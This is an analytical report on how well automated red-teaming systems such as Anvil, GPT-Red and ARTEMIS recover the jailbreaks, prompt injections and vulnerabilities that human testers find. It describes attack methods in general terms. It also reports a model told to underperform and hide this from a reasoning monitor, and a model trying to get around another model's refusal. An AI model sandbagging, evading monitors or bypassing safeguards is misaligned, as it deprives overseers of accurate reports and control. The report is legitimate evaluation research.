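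Anvil's better results are unlikely to be due to luck. The 24 pairs aren't independent, since each question appears three times, but Anvil did better overall on each of the eight questions. If people and Anvil were equally good, that would happen about once in 256 tries.

The human results may have been easy to beat, though. In one of Anthropic's biology bounties, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of eight questions. They found weaker jailbreaks for three others and presumably none for the remaining four, where any working jailbreak would have beaten the human result. The bounty also provides very little evidence about recall for severe findings, because recovering its single severe finding shows only that recall is above 5%, by the one-sided 95% limit used for small campaigns.

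Anthropic also compared the two best candidate universal jailbreaks from human participants in the latest bounty with three that Anvil had found. Anvil's were more severe both on average and in the worst case.

### The 54 strategies

To compare how the two sides attacked, the researchers sampled records from the human testers and from Anvil. Claude summarised the attacks and grouped them into 54 strategies. The table combines the counts with the scores that 智东西 reports:

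| Who used the strategy | Number | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 30 | Anvil had the higher average in 21 |
| Only people | 18 | Median 0.38 |
| Only Anvil | 6 | Median 0.65 |

People used 48 of the 54 strategies, and Anvil used 36. Anvil used 30 of the 48 that people used, so its recall is 62.5%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 75%. People used 30 of Anvil's 36, or 83%.

Anvil won on 23 of 24 questions and reached every harm at least as severely as people did, but it missed 18 of the strategies people tried, more than a third. A developer who fixed only the weaknesses Anvil exposed might leave some of those 18 strategies working.

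The count of 18 may overstate how much those strategies matter, because many of them probably led to weaker jailbreaks. Their median score was 0.38, compared with 0.65 for the six strategies that only Anvil used. But the median doesn't show how dangerous the highest-scoring strategy was. For a release decision, Anthropic would need to count how many of the 18 produced a high-severity jailbreak.

The 62.5% could be too low because it comes from samples. If Anvil used a strategy in 1% of its sessions and the researchers sampled 100 of them, they would have a 37% chance of missing it. Some of the strategies that only people seem to have used may therefore be in Anvil's unsampled sessions.

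The measured overlap could also be too high, because a strategy counts as shared even if people used it successfully on one question and Anvil used it on another. Counting each combination of strategy and harm would probably lower the overlap. Finer groups might also lower it, since Claude may have put quite different attacks under one heading.

Contamination could also raise the figure, because Anvil can start from strategies that researchers supply, and some of those may have come from the bounty submissions Anthropic received.

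### Scoring and access

Claude grouped the records, and Anthropic built Anvil on Claude. A model may recognise its own style of attack more easily than a person's, or miss a distinction that a biologist would consider important. Specialists could check the grouping by sorting a sample of the records without knowing which came from Anvil.

The severity scores need the same check. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic advised other developers to validate AI graders against human experts and to report statistical uncertainty. If a model scored the biology test, then by that standard experts need to confirm the 23 wins.

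Comparing only each side's best result makes scoring errors more important. Suppose a scorer wrongly gives a high rating to one harmless reply in 2,000. A system that draws 10,000 harmless replies will get about five such ratings, and one is enough to win the comparison. A person who submits a handful of jailbreaks will rarely benefit from such an error. Experts should therefore review at least the winning jailbreak in each of the 23 pairs.

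Anvil probably also had more access to the classifiers than the bounty hunters did. 智东西 reports that Anthropic's previous automated system lacked tools for probing the classifiers' scores, which implies that Anvil has them. Bounty hunters may have seen only whether the classifiers blocked an attack. A score is much more useful because it shows whether a change brought the attack closer to getting through.

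In a post about working with US and UK government testers, Anthropic wrote that deeper access led to more sophisticated discoveries. The testers received early versions of the safeguards, as well as models with different levels of protection, including none.

Anvil had another advantage over outside attackers, since its attacker model presumably ran without its own safeguards in the main tests. When turned on, the safeguards blocked 97% of the red-teaming sessions, 85% of them at the first request. Outsiders would also find the results hard to reproduce, because they would need an attacker model without those safeguards.

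The comparison can still guide what Anthropic runs before a release, but it doesn't show that Anvil is better at attacking than people with the same tools would be.

Anthropic's roadmap still lists red-teaming and bug bounties among the protections for its most powerful models, and the company hasn't proposed to stop using people. It presented its goal of automated red-teaming as a way to prepare for attackers more sophisticated than its existing methods could simulate.

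### The cyber test

Anvil's cyber test required the target model to complete whole tasks in a simulated environment without triggering its classifiers. One benchmark, ExploitBench V8, has 41 tasks based on old flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Another, ExploitGym, requires the model to exploit old flaws in open-source software and read a protected marker. Anthropic also used two internal benchmarks.

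The comparison with people paired six tasks from an internal benchmark called Cybertasks with four versions or configurations of the models, making 24 pairs. Outside experts tried 22 of them and reported breaking 11. Anthropic read the records and found that in nine of the 11, the experts had used another model with weak or no safeguards to write or run attack code. It disqualified those nine because its strict definition requires the guarded model to carry out every step itself.

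The experts' success rate therefore fell from 50% to 9% (two of 22 pairs). Anvil broke all 24, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours for each.

The strict definition is reasonable because if an unguarded model wrote the attack, the guarded model's filters may not have failed. But attackers can also use several models. If the guarded model solved the hard part of a task and the unguarded model did only the step that the filters would have caught, the attacker still got dangerous help. Such a case belongs on a reference list if the policy is based on how much the guarded model contributed.

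The reviewers should also check the records of Anvil's 24 successes for the same kind of outside help. Anvil's attacker is a capable model that presumably ran without safeguards, so it could have worked out the attack itself and left the guarded target model to carry it out. The reviewers need to confirm that the target supplied the missing skill in each case.

Anvil broke every pair that the experts broke, so its recall on this test is 100% if each pair counts once. Under the strict definition, that means two recoveries out of two, which shows only that recall is above 22%. If all 11 reported breaks count, the lower limit rises to 76%, but pairs that share a task aren't independent. Neither figure measures whether Anvil found the same routes as the experts, including the one that combined models.

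False alarms should be less of a problem here than in biology, because a program can check whether a model has read a protected marker. Completing a task still doesn't show how severe a jailbreak is, since one that only exploits an old flaw might rate 0 on Anthropic's draft scale.

In a separate effort on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, two outside teams spent more than 225 hours and made more than 42,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak, so their results can't be used to measure recall either.

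Anthropic also compared Anvil with its previous best automated system on 124 Cybertasks tasks. With similar attack budgets, Anvil completed 118 and the older system completed 75. The older system could return to an earlier point in a conversation, but it lacked Anvil's tools for exploring complex strategies and probing classifier scores. These tools may explain much of the difference, which suggests that human testers might also do considerably better with them.

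Anvil's success also depends on the Claude model it uses, with stronger models generally breaking more safeguards.

### The reasoning-leak test

Anthropic also tested whether attackers could make a guarded model reveal the hidden reasoning it produces before answering. The researchers scored each leak by how complete it was and set a threshold for serious leaks.

Anvil found its first serious leak after 435 requests. Human experts needed more than 27 hours and about 102,200 requests, or 235 times as many, a ratio that 智东西 put in its headline.

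The ratio of 235 is unreliable because it compares only one first success on each side. If every request on a given side has the same independent chance of success, the number of requests before the first success varies widely, and a 95% interval for the true ratio runs from about 6 to 9,000. Anvil was still very probably more efficient.

Results from later in the test are more convincing. Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks by the time it had sent as many requests as the experts needed for their first serious leak. The worst leaks found by Anvil and by the experts were about equally serious. Anthropic described Anvil's main advantage as efficiency and scale.

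The experts almost certainly used scripts if the 27 hours and 102,200 requests describe the same search, since that is about one request per second. Over the whole campaign they sent about 2.04 million requests, compared with 132,000 for Anvil. Scripts can send many repetitive requests with little computation, whereas Anvil uses a powerful model to plan its next attempt. Request counts leave out the computation used for that planning.

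No recall figure is available for this test. To calculate one, Anthropic would have to check which of the experts' successful strategies and tasks also appeared in Anvil's results. Similarly serious leaks don't establish recall, because the experts and Anvil could have reached them on different tasks.

### Static, adaptive and live results

Anthropic used Anvil to improve the filters that prevent reasoning leaks, and measured the improvement in three ways. The static test replayed fixed attacks. The adaptive test let Anvil respond to the filters and counted how many requests it needed before half of its sessions produced a serious leak. The third measurement used actual API traffic to estimate how often attempts to extract reasoning succeeded.

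| Measurement | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Static: attacks that the filter missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Adaptive: requests needed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Adaptive: requests needed, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Live: successful extraction, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Live: successful extraction, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

All the results improved, but by very different amounts. The static miss rate fell by a factor of nearly 80, while Anvil needed only about three times as many requests as before. A developer who looked only at the static test would conclude that the problem was almost solved, even though an attacker able to put in three times the effort might barely notice the change.

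The static result is the easiest to improve, because developers can adjust a filter until it catches the attacks on a fixed list. The adaptive result is closer to what a determined attacker would face, but it applies only to attackers who work like Anvil. The live result reflects what people tried, and depends on who was attacking at the time and whether Anthropic's monitoring recognised their attempts. If skilled attackers gave up or moved to another model, the success rate could fall without any improvement in the filter.

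The 0% for Fable 5.1 is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If there were only 50, the true success rate could be almost 6%. Anthropic made other changes to its protections during the same period, and acknowledges that it can't attribute the whole improvement in live traffic to Anvil.

Anthropic built a faster version of the adaptive test from 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. The faster version cut testing time from about a day to three hours and ranked the filter versions by strength in the same order. It's a sensible way to compare versions, but it starts with strategies already known to work, so its results shouldn't count as recall of new human findings.

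### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people succeeded in 13%. These rates don't determine GPT-Red's recall, which is the share of human successes that it also achieved. If there were 100 scenarios, GPT-Red could have failed in all 13 where people succeeded, or in none of them.

OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red is weaker at attacks that need a lot of back-and-forth with the target. Human attackers often work this way, as Anthropic noted in the advice Ryan reports.

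Suppose eight of the 13 human successes in the example came from long conversations and GPT-Red failed on all eight. It could still break 84 scenarios in total, but its recall would be at most five out of 13, or 38%. Its average success rate would not show that it had missed the attacks for which OpenAI still needed people.

OpenAI promised a paper on GPT-Red. To support a claim that GPT-Red can replace human testers, the paper would need to compare the success of both in each scenario and separate short attacks from long ones.

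### How the comparisons measure up

The table shows the published results on the three measures needed to judge a replacement. A dash means the results described here include no usable figure.

| Comparison | Recall | False alarms | Severity agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | Can't be calculated, because people and software tested different versions | – | – |
| ASL-3 report, 2025 | Can't be calculated, for the same reason | – | – |
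| Anvil, biology | 62.5% of human strategies | – | More severe results in 23 of 24 pairs, but no check of the scorer against experts |
| Anvil, cyber | 100% of broken pairs, but only 2 under the strict definition | Probably few, where a program can check success | – |
| Anvil, reasoning leaks | – | – | Worst leaks similar on both sides, but no check of the scorer against experts |
| GPT-Red | Anywhere from 0% to 100% | – | – |

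Anthropic probably has the records needed to complete the biology row. Outside specialists reviewing those records should start with the 18 strategies that only people used, because one high-severity jailbreak among them would matter more to a release decision than another win on the eight bounty questions.

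## Comparisons in research papers and security competitions

Outside researchers have published more detail than developers about who attacked what and which attacks worked. Three studies from 2025 compare human testers with automated ones. None calculates recall, but their data allow rough estimates. In one, an automated attack succeeded in about 69% of the scenarios that people had broken. In another, the better version of an AI agent found at most about 16% of the vulnerabilities that ten professionals had found, although it outscored nine of them.

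### People and software against the same defences

*The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tests 12 defences that other teams had proposed against jailbreaks or prompt injection.

| Type | Defences | How they work | Highest automated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Added text reminds the model what it should do | 98% to 100% |
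| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | The model learns from examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | A separate model screens for attacks | 71% to 99% |
| Secret checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | A hidden test shows whether an attack has diverted the model | 95% for MELON; Data Sentinel failed in every case |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing against fixed lists of old attacks or weak automated ones. The researchers instead adapted their attacks to each defence.

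The comparison between software and people used an automated search. A language model wrote new versions of an attack, a second model scored each attempt from 1 to 10, and a program kept a varied collection of promising attempts for the first model to improve. The search could send up to 800 queries per scenario.

The human attackers took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They wrote text that an AI agent would encounter while doing a task for its user, and tried to make the agent do something else, such as send an unauthorised email. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. At least one person beat every challenge.

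The search and the competition shared 29 scenarios. People collectively succeeded in all 29, and the search succeeded in 69%, which must be 20. Because people succeeded in every scenario, the search's success rate is also its recall, with a 95% interval of about 51% to 83%. A static attack template succeeded in none of the scenarios in the paper's human comparison.

This recall uses a generous matching rule, since a scenario counts as recovered even if the search broke it in a different way from the competitors. Requiring the same strategy would probably lower the recall. The researchers looked briefly at the search's successful attacks and found no strategy that was new to the literature or the internet.

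However, a developer deciding whether to trust one of these defences would have reached the same conclusion from the search as from the human campaign. The search's lowest success rate was 47%, against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini protected by Spotlighting, and no developer would call a defence robust if it failed that often. The study therefore supports the claim that an adaptive attacker can lead to the same decision as a human campaign when a defence is weak. It gives less support for using the search to find individual failures to fix, because the search missed nine of the 29.

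The static template was a much worse basis for decisions. It never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without an added defence, while the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of cases.

### Why that comparison is hard to interpret

An appendix to *The Attacker Moves Second* gives two general reasons why people and software are hard to compare. The first is that competitors' skill varies widely. Many submissions come from beginners or people who send the same thing repeatedly, so the average submission is a poor measure of what an expert could do.

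In the competition, 43.7% of submissions against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded when Spotlighting was protecting the model, compared with 28.8% when it had no defence. The success rate was higher with the defence than without it in 17 of the 30 such comparisons. The defences probably didn't help the attackers. Different people may have tried different challenges, and the scoring rewarded short attacks, so someone who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions.

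The second reason is that each attempt takes a person far longer than it takes a machine. Counting attempts until the first success would therefore make the software look inefficient even if it succeeded sooner than the person.

Treating all the competitors as one attacker avoids the problem of averages, but it gives people many more chances than the search had, since hundreds may have tried the same scenario. The search made only one run per scenario. The researchers think it would do significantly better with several, because its results varied a lot between runs.

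Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than it. Comparing the search with individual people is relevant to a developer who would otherwise hire one tester, although three people are too few to settle which does better. If the alternative is a large competition, the relevant comparison is with the whole group.

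The search also had some advantages. It received the filters' confidence scores, while competitors didn't know whether a defence was present. To score, competitors had to make the agent complete both the user's task and the attacker's, although the paper's main counts of human successes drop the user-task requirement to match the search.

People had a much larger lead in an earlier study. According to a review quoted in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), they succeeded 51.7% of the time against one defence, compared with 8.3% for a combination of automated attacks. By 2026, Anvil and GPT-Red were outperforming people on yield. The tasks differ too much to establish a trend. But the 69% comes from attacks that ran on 2025 models, and a search with a newer model might well recover more.

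### Solving puzzles with and without scripts

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (April 2025) analyses records from Crucible, a free platform where people practise attacking language models. In a typical puzzle, a model is given a secret string and told not to reveal it. Users can type into a chat window or write a program to send messages, and the platform supplies sample code for such programs.

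Dreadnode, the company that runs Crucible, studied 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles over 400 days. Its main result counts each user's work on one puzzle as a single case. Users solved the puzzle in 69.5% of cases that involved automation and 47.6% of those that didn't.

Only 347 of about 6,600 entries (5.2%) involved automation. Users solved the puzzle in 76.9% of the 160 entries that relied entirely on automated sessions, and in 63.1% of the 187 that combined automated and manual sessions. Even in the fully automated entries, a person presumably wrote or adapted the script, chose the puzzle and decided when to stop. The study therefore compares people who used scripts with people who didn't, rather than an automated suite with a human campaign.

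Users also chose whether to automate. Suppose skilled users account for 15% of entries and solve 70% of their puzzles whether or not they automate, while everyone else solves 44%. If a third of the skilled users' entries are automated and no others are, automated entries will succeed 70% of the time and manual ones about 47%. The gap would be about as large as Crucible's, even though automation made no difference.

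The researchers also discuss selection by difficulty: people rarely automate puzzles they can solve quickly by hand, so automation is more common on hard puzzles. A rough calculation from the paper's figures for each puzzle suggests this has little effect on the result. If the automated entries had succeeded at the manual rate for each puzzle, about 48% of them would have succeeded, almost the same as the overall manual rate. The remaining possible explanations for the gap are skill, persistence and the effect of automation itself.

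Persistence could explain much of the difference. The paper reports an average of 472.5 attempts per session for automated work and 8.0 for manual work, but these figures match the total number of attempts only if they are averages per entry. On that reading, an automated entry had about 59 times as many attempts as a manual one. People working by hand solved one puzzle for every 17 attempts, while people using automation solved one for every 680.

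The way Dreadnode sorted the sessions probably widens the gap further. It labelled sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated, so someone who tried a puzzle twice and left would normally count as a manual failure, even though two tries hardly test what manual work can achieve.

For less obvious sessions, Dreadnode used a trained classifier and two language models as judges. Claude 3.7 identified 580 automated sessions and GPT-4o identified 881. The researchers acknowledge that their method probably labels some manual sessions as automated.

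Random assignment would solve most of these problems. The platform could ask the same users to work by hand on some randomly chosen puzzles and with a program on others, with equal time for each. Any remaining difference would be much stronger evidence about the effect of automation.

### A set puzzle and an unknown failure

The table in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* shows that people working by hand solved 28 of the 30 Crucible puzzles and people using automation solved 27 of those 28, so automation's recall, counted by puzzle, was 96%. Only about two people tried to automate the puzzle it missed. Automation also solved the two puzzles that the table lists as unsolved by hand, though the paper's text gives a manual solving time for one of them.

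This 96% is weak evidence about whether automation can replace a red-teaming campaign. A puzzle's designer has already decided what the failure is and made sure it exists. The player knows what to look for, and the platform confirms success automatically when the player submits the secret. A script can therefore keep trying variations until one works. In one example from the paper, an automated session got a model to reveal protected database contents on its 614th attempt.

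Red-teamers often have none of this help. They have to think of a harm, decide whether the model's behaviour counts as a failure, and persuade a reviewer that it matters. If the model gives a confident but unsafe answer to an ordinary question, the tester gets no signal that they have succeeded. Crucible is one of the tests Gaikwad had in mind when criticising fixed lists of harms.

The puzzles resemble the part of red teaming that tests rules a developer already has in mind, such as that a model must not reveal a password. The Crucible results are a reason to try automation for that part, but they can't show whether a suite would detect a kind of failure that nobody had written a puzzle about.

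In the study, people who solved a puzzle by hand took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automation, partly because people rarely automate easy puzzles. Still, one person extracted a secret in 12 attempts by presenting the request as a guessing game. The researchers suggest that people should come up with such ideas and software should then test many variations.

### Ten professionals and an AI agent on a live network

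The study of ARTEMIS, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, required participants to discover unknown failures in a university computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for vulnerabilities for at least ten hours, and gave them all the same instructions and similar computers to work from.

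The researchers tested two versions of ARTEMIS. One ran entirely on GPT-5, and the other combined models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten hours.

Together, the professionals found 49 distinct valid vulnerabilities, and each found between 3 and 13. Each version of ARTEMIS submitted 11 reports. Nine of the mixed version's reports were valid (82%), compared with six of the GPT-5 version's (55%).

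The overall ranking combined severity with technical difficulty. A critical vulnerability earned 8 points, a high one 5, a medium one 3, a low one 2 and an informational one 1. Participants also received points for how hard each flaw was to detect and exploit, and lost a few points if they confirmed a flaw without exploiting it. The mixed version scored 95.2 and came second, behind a professional with 111.4. The GPT-5 version scored 53.2, just ahead of the sixth-best professional at 53.0.

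These scores measure yield rather than the share of the professionals' findings that each version recovered. At least one of the mixed version's nine valid findings, a flaw in an older server, was missing from the professionals' list. If each report counts as one vulnerability, the mixed version recovered at most eight of the 49, or 16%. By the same reasoning, the GPT-5 version recovered at most five, or 10%. A report that covered several flaws could raise these limits a little.

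Recall is low partly because the study compares one agent with ten people. The two most productive professionals each submitted 13 valid findings, or about 27% of the list, and most vulnerabilities were found by only one or two people. An agent can therefore beat nearly every individual and still be a poor substitute for the group. Ten copies of ARTEMIS would have made a fairer comparison, although they might have kept finding the same flaws.

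### Missed vulnerabilities, false alarms and severity

ARTEMIS's most common miss was a Windows machine that anyone could control remotely through a web page. Eight of the ten professionals found it. ARTEMIS had trouble using graphical interfaces, and the GPT-5 version instead reported minor configuration problems in the same system and moved on. A red-teaming suite could fail similarly if it reported a mildly inappropriate reply and ended the conversation before the model said something dangerous.

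ARTEMIS also benefited from working on the command line. The professionals gave up on the older server because their browsers blocked its outdated encryption, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in. The agent and the professionals missed different things because they used different tools, which is a good reason to use both.

Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task and Incalmo stalled early, so all three agents reported no vulnerabilities. A red-teaming suite can also return an empty report because its attacker model refused to attack, so its operators should check the logs before concluding that the target resisted the attacks.

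*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* lists every report with the submitter's own severity rating and the researchers' final rating. It doesn't calculate agreement between the two, but readers can do so from the list. The next table combines both versions of ARTEMIS.

| | Professionals | ARTEMIS |
|---|---|---|
| Reports submitted | 71 | 22 |
| Valid reports | 69 (97%) | 15 (68%) |
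| False alarms | 1 | 6 |
| Duplicates | 1 | 1 |
| Valid reports with the same severity rating as the researchers' | 43 of 69 (62%) | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Critical findings that the submitter also rated critical | 13 of 27 | 6 of 7 |
| Critical ratings that the researchers upheld, leaving out duplicates | 13 of 15 | 6 of 9 |

ARTEMIS raised far more false alarms, even though it has a module that tries to reproduce each vulnerability before submitting it. In one case it reported that a default password had worked, because the server had returned "200 OK". The server had actually sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once.

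ARTEMIS seemed to rate severity surprisingly well, recognising six of its seven critical findings as critical, whereas the professionals underrated about half of theirs. However, with only seven such findings from ARTEMIS, the uncertainty intervals for the two groups overlap. Many of the professionals' reports also concerned the same few flaws, so one shared misjudgment could count several times. The researchers may also have seen the submitter's rating before choosing their own, which would inflate agreement for both ARTEMIS and the professionals.

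The study has other limits. Penetration tests usually last one or two weeks, so ten hours gave the professionals little time for slow methods. The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed some actions they would normally block. The professional who placed first had studied the network from outside before receiving the assigned computer. The researchers say the sample was too small for statistical tests.

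The agents were cheaper before counting human supervision. Sixteen hours of the GPT-5 version cost $291, and the mixed version cost $944. These costs exclude the work of a researcher, who watched the agents the whole time and could stop them, and of a member of the IT department, who monitored the network.

### The same design for a language model

ARTEMIS tested computer systems, so its results aren't evidence about model safety. Its design, however, would suit a red-teaming comparison better than a puzzle platform would, because nobody told the participants what they would find and reviewers checked every report. For a language model, it might work like this:

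1. Ten professional red-teamers work separately on the same frozen model, with the same tools and instructions. The organisers record their sessions.
2. The suite attacks that version with the same access, in several independent runs.
3. Both sides submit failures on the same form, with a proposed severity.
4. Experts who don't know the source of a report decide whether it is valid and how severe it is, without seeing the proposed severity.
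5. The organisers publish every report, including the rejected ones, and a grid showing who found each failure.
6. They give the suite increasingly specific hints about the failures it missed.

The grid would give recall directly. It would also show how much of the campaign's list each professional found, so the organisers could compare the suite with a typical extra tester.

Confirming findings and identifying duplicates would be harder for AI models than for a network. An expert can often confirm a security flaw by exploiting it, but may need a detailed policy to decide whether a model's reply is harmful. Two reports about the same password on the same server are clearly duplicates, but two conversations that use similar role-play may or may not be.

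Ten hours per person would probably produce too few severe findings. Ten professionals produced 49 findings of all severities on the network, and a developer who wants to replace human red-teamers with an automated suite for severe harms needs at least 29 severe findings, even if the suite finds them all.

### Is there a held-out recall study from 2026?

No study from 2026 appears to report an automated suite's recall against a held-out human campaign on a language model. Among the developers' tests, Anvil's estimated 62.5% comes closest to this, but the human findings in that comparison may not have been fully held out.

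In a December 2025 paper, Wei and colleagues report how many vulnerabilities the experts and the automated search each found, but not how many of the experts' findings the search reproduced. The search found 47 vulnerabilities, 21 of them of high severity, and 12 new attack patterns. Two other automated methods found 18 and 23 vulnerabilities.

Dreadnode's follow-up to the Crucible study, *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describes a more automated approach. An operator states the aim in ordinary language, and an agent chooses the attacks and scorers. But the case study starts from 68 preset goals for attacking Meta's Llama Scout, so it doesn't measure how many of a human campaign's findings the agent would reproduce.

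The final table shows what these studies report and what readers can work out from the published data.

| Study | Recall | False alarms | Severity agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Attacker Moves Second* | Not stated as such; 20 of 29 scenarios (69%) | Researchers checked attacks by hand but give no rate | – |
| *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* | Not stated; 27 of 28 set puzzles (96%) | Few possible, because the secret proves success | – |
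| *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* | Not stated; at most 8 of 49 (16%) for the better version | Reported; 18% and 45% of reports invalid, including one duplicate | Not calculated; 11 of 15 ratings match |
| Wei and colleagues | Can't be calculated from the totals | Overall detection accuracy only | – |

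## Why such comparisons are rarely reported

When OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a model, it usually publishes its safety results in a system card or model card. Evidence that a developer's automated tests find the problems that human red-teamers find would naturally appear there. The cards describe a great deal of testing, but they seem to contain little or no such evidence.

### What four recent cards report

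The table covers four documents. For GPT-6 Astra, it draws on all of OpenAI's chapters on robustness and safeguards. The other three are OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (February 2026). For these, the table draws only on the executive summary or a passage about testing, so a dash in their rows doesn't rule out a figure elsewhere in the card.

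| Card | Human red-teaming | Automated testing | Overlap | Suite's false alarms | Severity agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Yes, by four outside organisations | Yes, static and adaptive | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Yes, by experts and external testers | Yes, over 700,000 GPU-hours | – | – | – |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | Not specified in the summary | Yes, a suite of evaluations | – | – | – |
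| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not part of the published scores | Yes | – | – | – |

Google DeepMind states that its published safety scores come from automated evaluations, not from human evaluation or red teaming. The AI Agent Index quotes a Google statement that staff and external raters also red-team the Gemini app, so the scores in the model card cover only part of the company's safety testing.

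The missing figures would show how often a test suite reports a failure that experts would reject. Some published figures look similar but measure how often safeguards get in the way of legitimate users. For example, Anthropic writes that it is trying to reduce its classifiers' false-positive rate, and SecureBio found that Astra's safeguards allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

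OpenAI does publish recall for another kind of software, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide this, then counted how often the monitor noticed. Recall was below 11%, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A suite's recall is calculated the same way, with human findings in place of known violations, so OpenAI is clearly familiar with the method.

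Four cards from three companies are too few to show that nobody reports such comparisons, and other developers, such as Meta, may report them more often. Anthropic's tests of Anvil are a partial exception, although the company published them separately from its system cards.

### Obstacles that the developers' documents show

The developers don't say in these documents why they leave the comparison out. The documents show several obstacles to making it, but the link between those obstacles and the omission is an inference.

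The best-documented obstacle is that developers run campaigns to find problems and fix them. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI writes that it reproduces, mitigates and retests jailbreaks as people report them. It also tracked findings and repairs throughout Astra's testing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI adjusted the refusals of both new models in its November *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks get worse. Responsible developers should make such fixes, but the model the testers attacked may no longer exist when somebody thinks of running the suite on it.

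Suppose the developer in the invented campaign fixes all 20 high-severity findings as the testers report them, then runs the suite on the repaired model. The suite recovers 73 of the remaining 100 findings, so its recall is 73%, slightly better than the 70% it would have scored on the original model. But the comparison now contains no severe findings, so the nine that the suite would have missed are no longer counted. The developer could easily avoid this by saving a copy of the original model before the repairs start and running the suite on that copy.

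The tests also change, so a validation of one version wouldn't automatically apply to a later one. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards generally aren't comparable with Astra's, because its policies, graders and datasets evolve. In one test, a model has to respect a refusal from a second model that reviews its commands. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of attempts in the original Astra card, and in 7.3% in an appendix added 19 days later, after OpenAI had slightly updated the test.

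Severe findings are also scarce. The four outside organisations that tested Astra found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, and Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Opus 5.5. A campaign without severe findings can't validate a suite for severe harms, but it could still provide useful figures for milder ones. OpenAI doesn't say how many lesser findings the four organisations made or how many reports it rejected, so readers can't tell whether there were too few findings for any comparison or whether only severe ones were missing.

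Those two results also show that there is no shared definition of success. OpenAI's criteria covered jailbreaks that unlocked forbidden behaviour, whereas Anthropic's statement concerns only critical-severity jailbreaks. A jailbreak that gave moderately useful help might therefore count as a finding at OpenAI but be consistent with a clean result at Anthropic.

VentureBeat found a similar mismatch in how Anthropic and OpenAI reported robustness for their 2025 models. Anthropic reported preventing 96% of prompt injections when a model used tools, and 99.4% with extra safeguards. OpenAI reported scores of 0.86 for how well o3 and o4-mini handled conflicts between system and developer instructions. Readers can't compare these figures directly. After DEF CON in 2024, CSET still had more basic questions, including what red-teaming measures and what assurance automated red-teaming can provide.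 A company that published a recall figure today would have to defend its own definitions of a finding and a match, because it would have no standard to cite.

Finally, some details are dangerous to publish. OpenAI describes the safeguards chapter of the Astra card as a public summary of an internal report containing material that could help attackers. This is direct evidence that OpenAI withholds details of attacks and defences for safety reasons, but it doesn't explain why a developer would withhold a count.

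### Explanations that rest on inference

Confidentiality terms may prevent contractors from publishing what they found. Gray Swan, which tests models for AI companies, wrote in December 2026 that much of the companies' evaluation data remains private, and it distinguishes its private work for them from its public evaluations. Contracts plausibly account for some of this privacy. But a developer can usually publish its own results, so contracts better explain why contractors don't publish than why developers don't.

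Another likely reason is the expert time these comparisons take. In the invented campaign, checking samples of flags and unflagged replies takes 68 expert hours, and having a second expert rate the severity of all 120 findings, at 20 minutes each, adds 40. The total of 108 hours is nearly three weeks of one specialist's work, and it doesn't include the time needed to match pairs.

That is expensive but within reach of a large developer. For its biology tests, OpenAI had 19 scientists with doctorates answer one set of questions and 12 answer another, so that it could compare its models with them. It also held a two-day workshop on threats with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders, which comes to 50 person-days. Money alone therefore doesn't explain the missing comparison. Timing may matter more, because the same specialists are busiest just before a release.

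Developers also release models quickly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists ten cards in the Gemini family with a publication or update date between 21 July and 5 November 2026, or about one every 11 days. Some are for image and audio models or may be minor updates. Even so, a developer that ran a two-week campaign and a careful comparison for every card would soon fall behind. It could validate its suite once per model family, but it would then have to argue that the result applies across the family.

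The remaining explanation is reputational risk. If a company has already reduced human testing and then discovers that its suite recovers only 55% of severe findings, publishing the result would cast doubt on the new model and on every earlier release that relied on the suite. There is no direct evidence that any of these developers has suppressed such a result.

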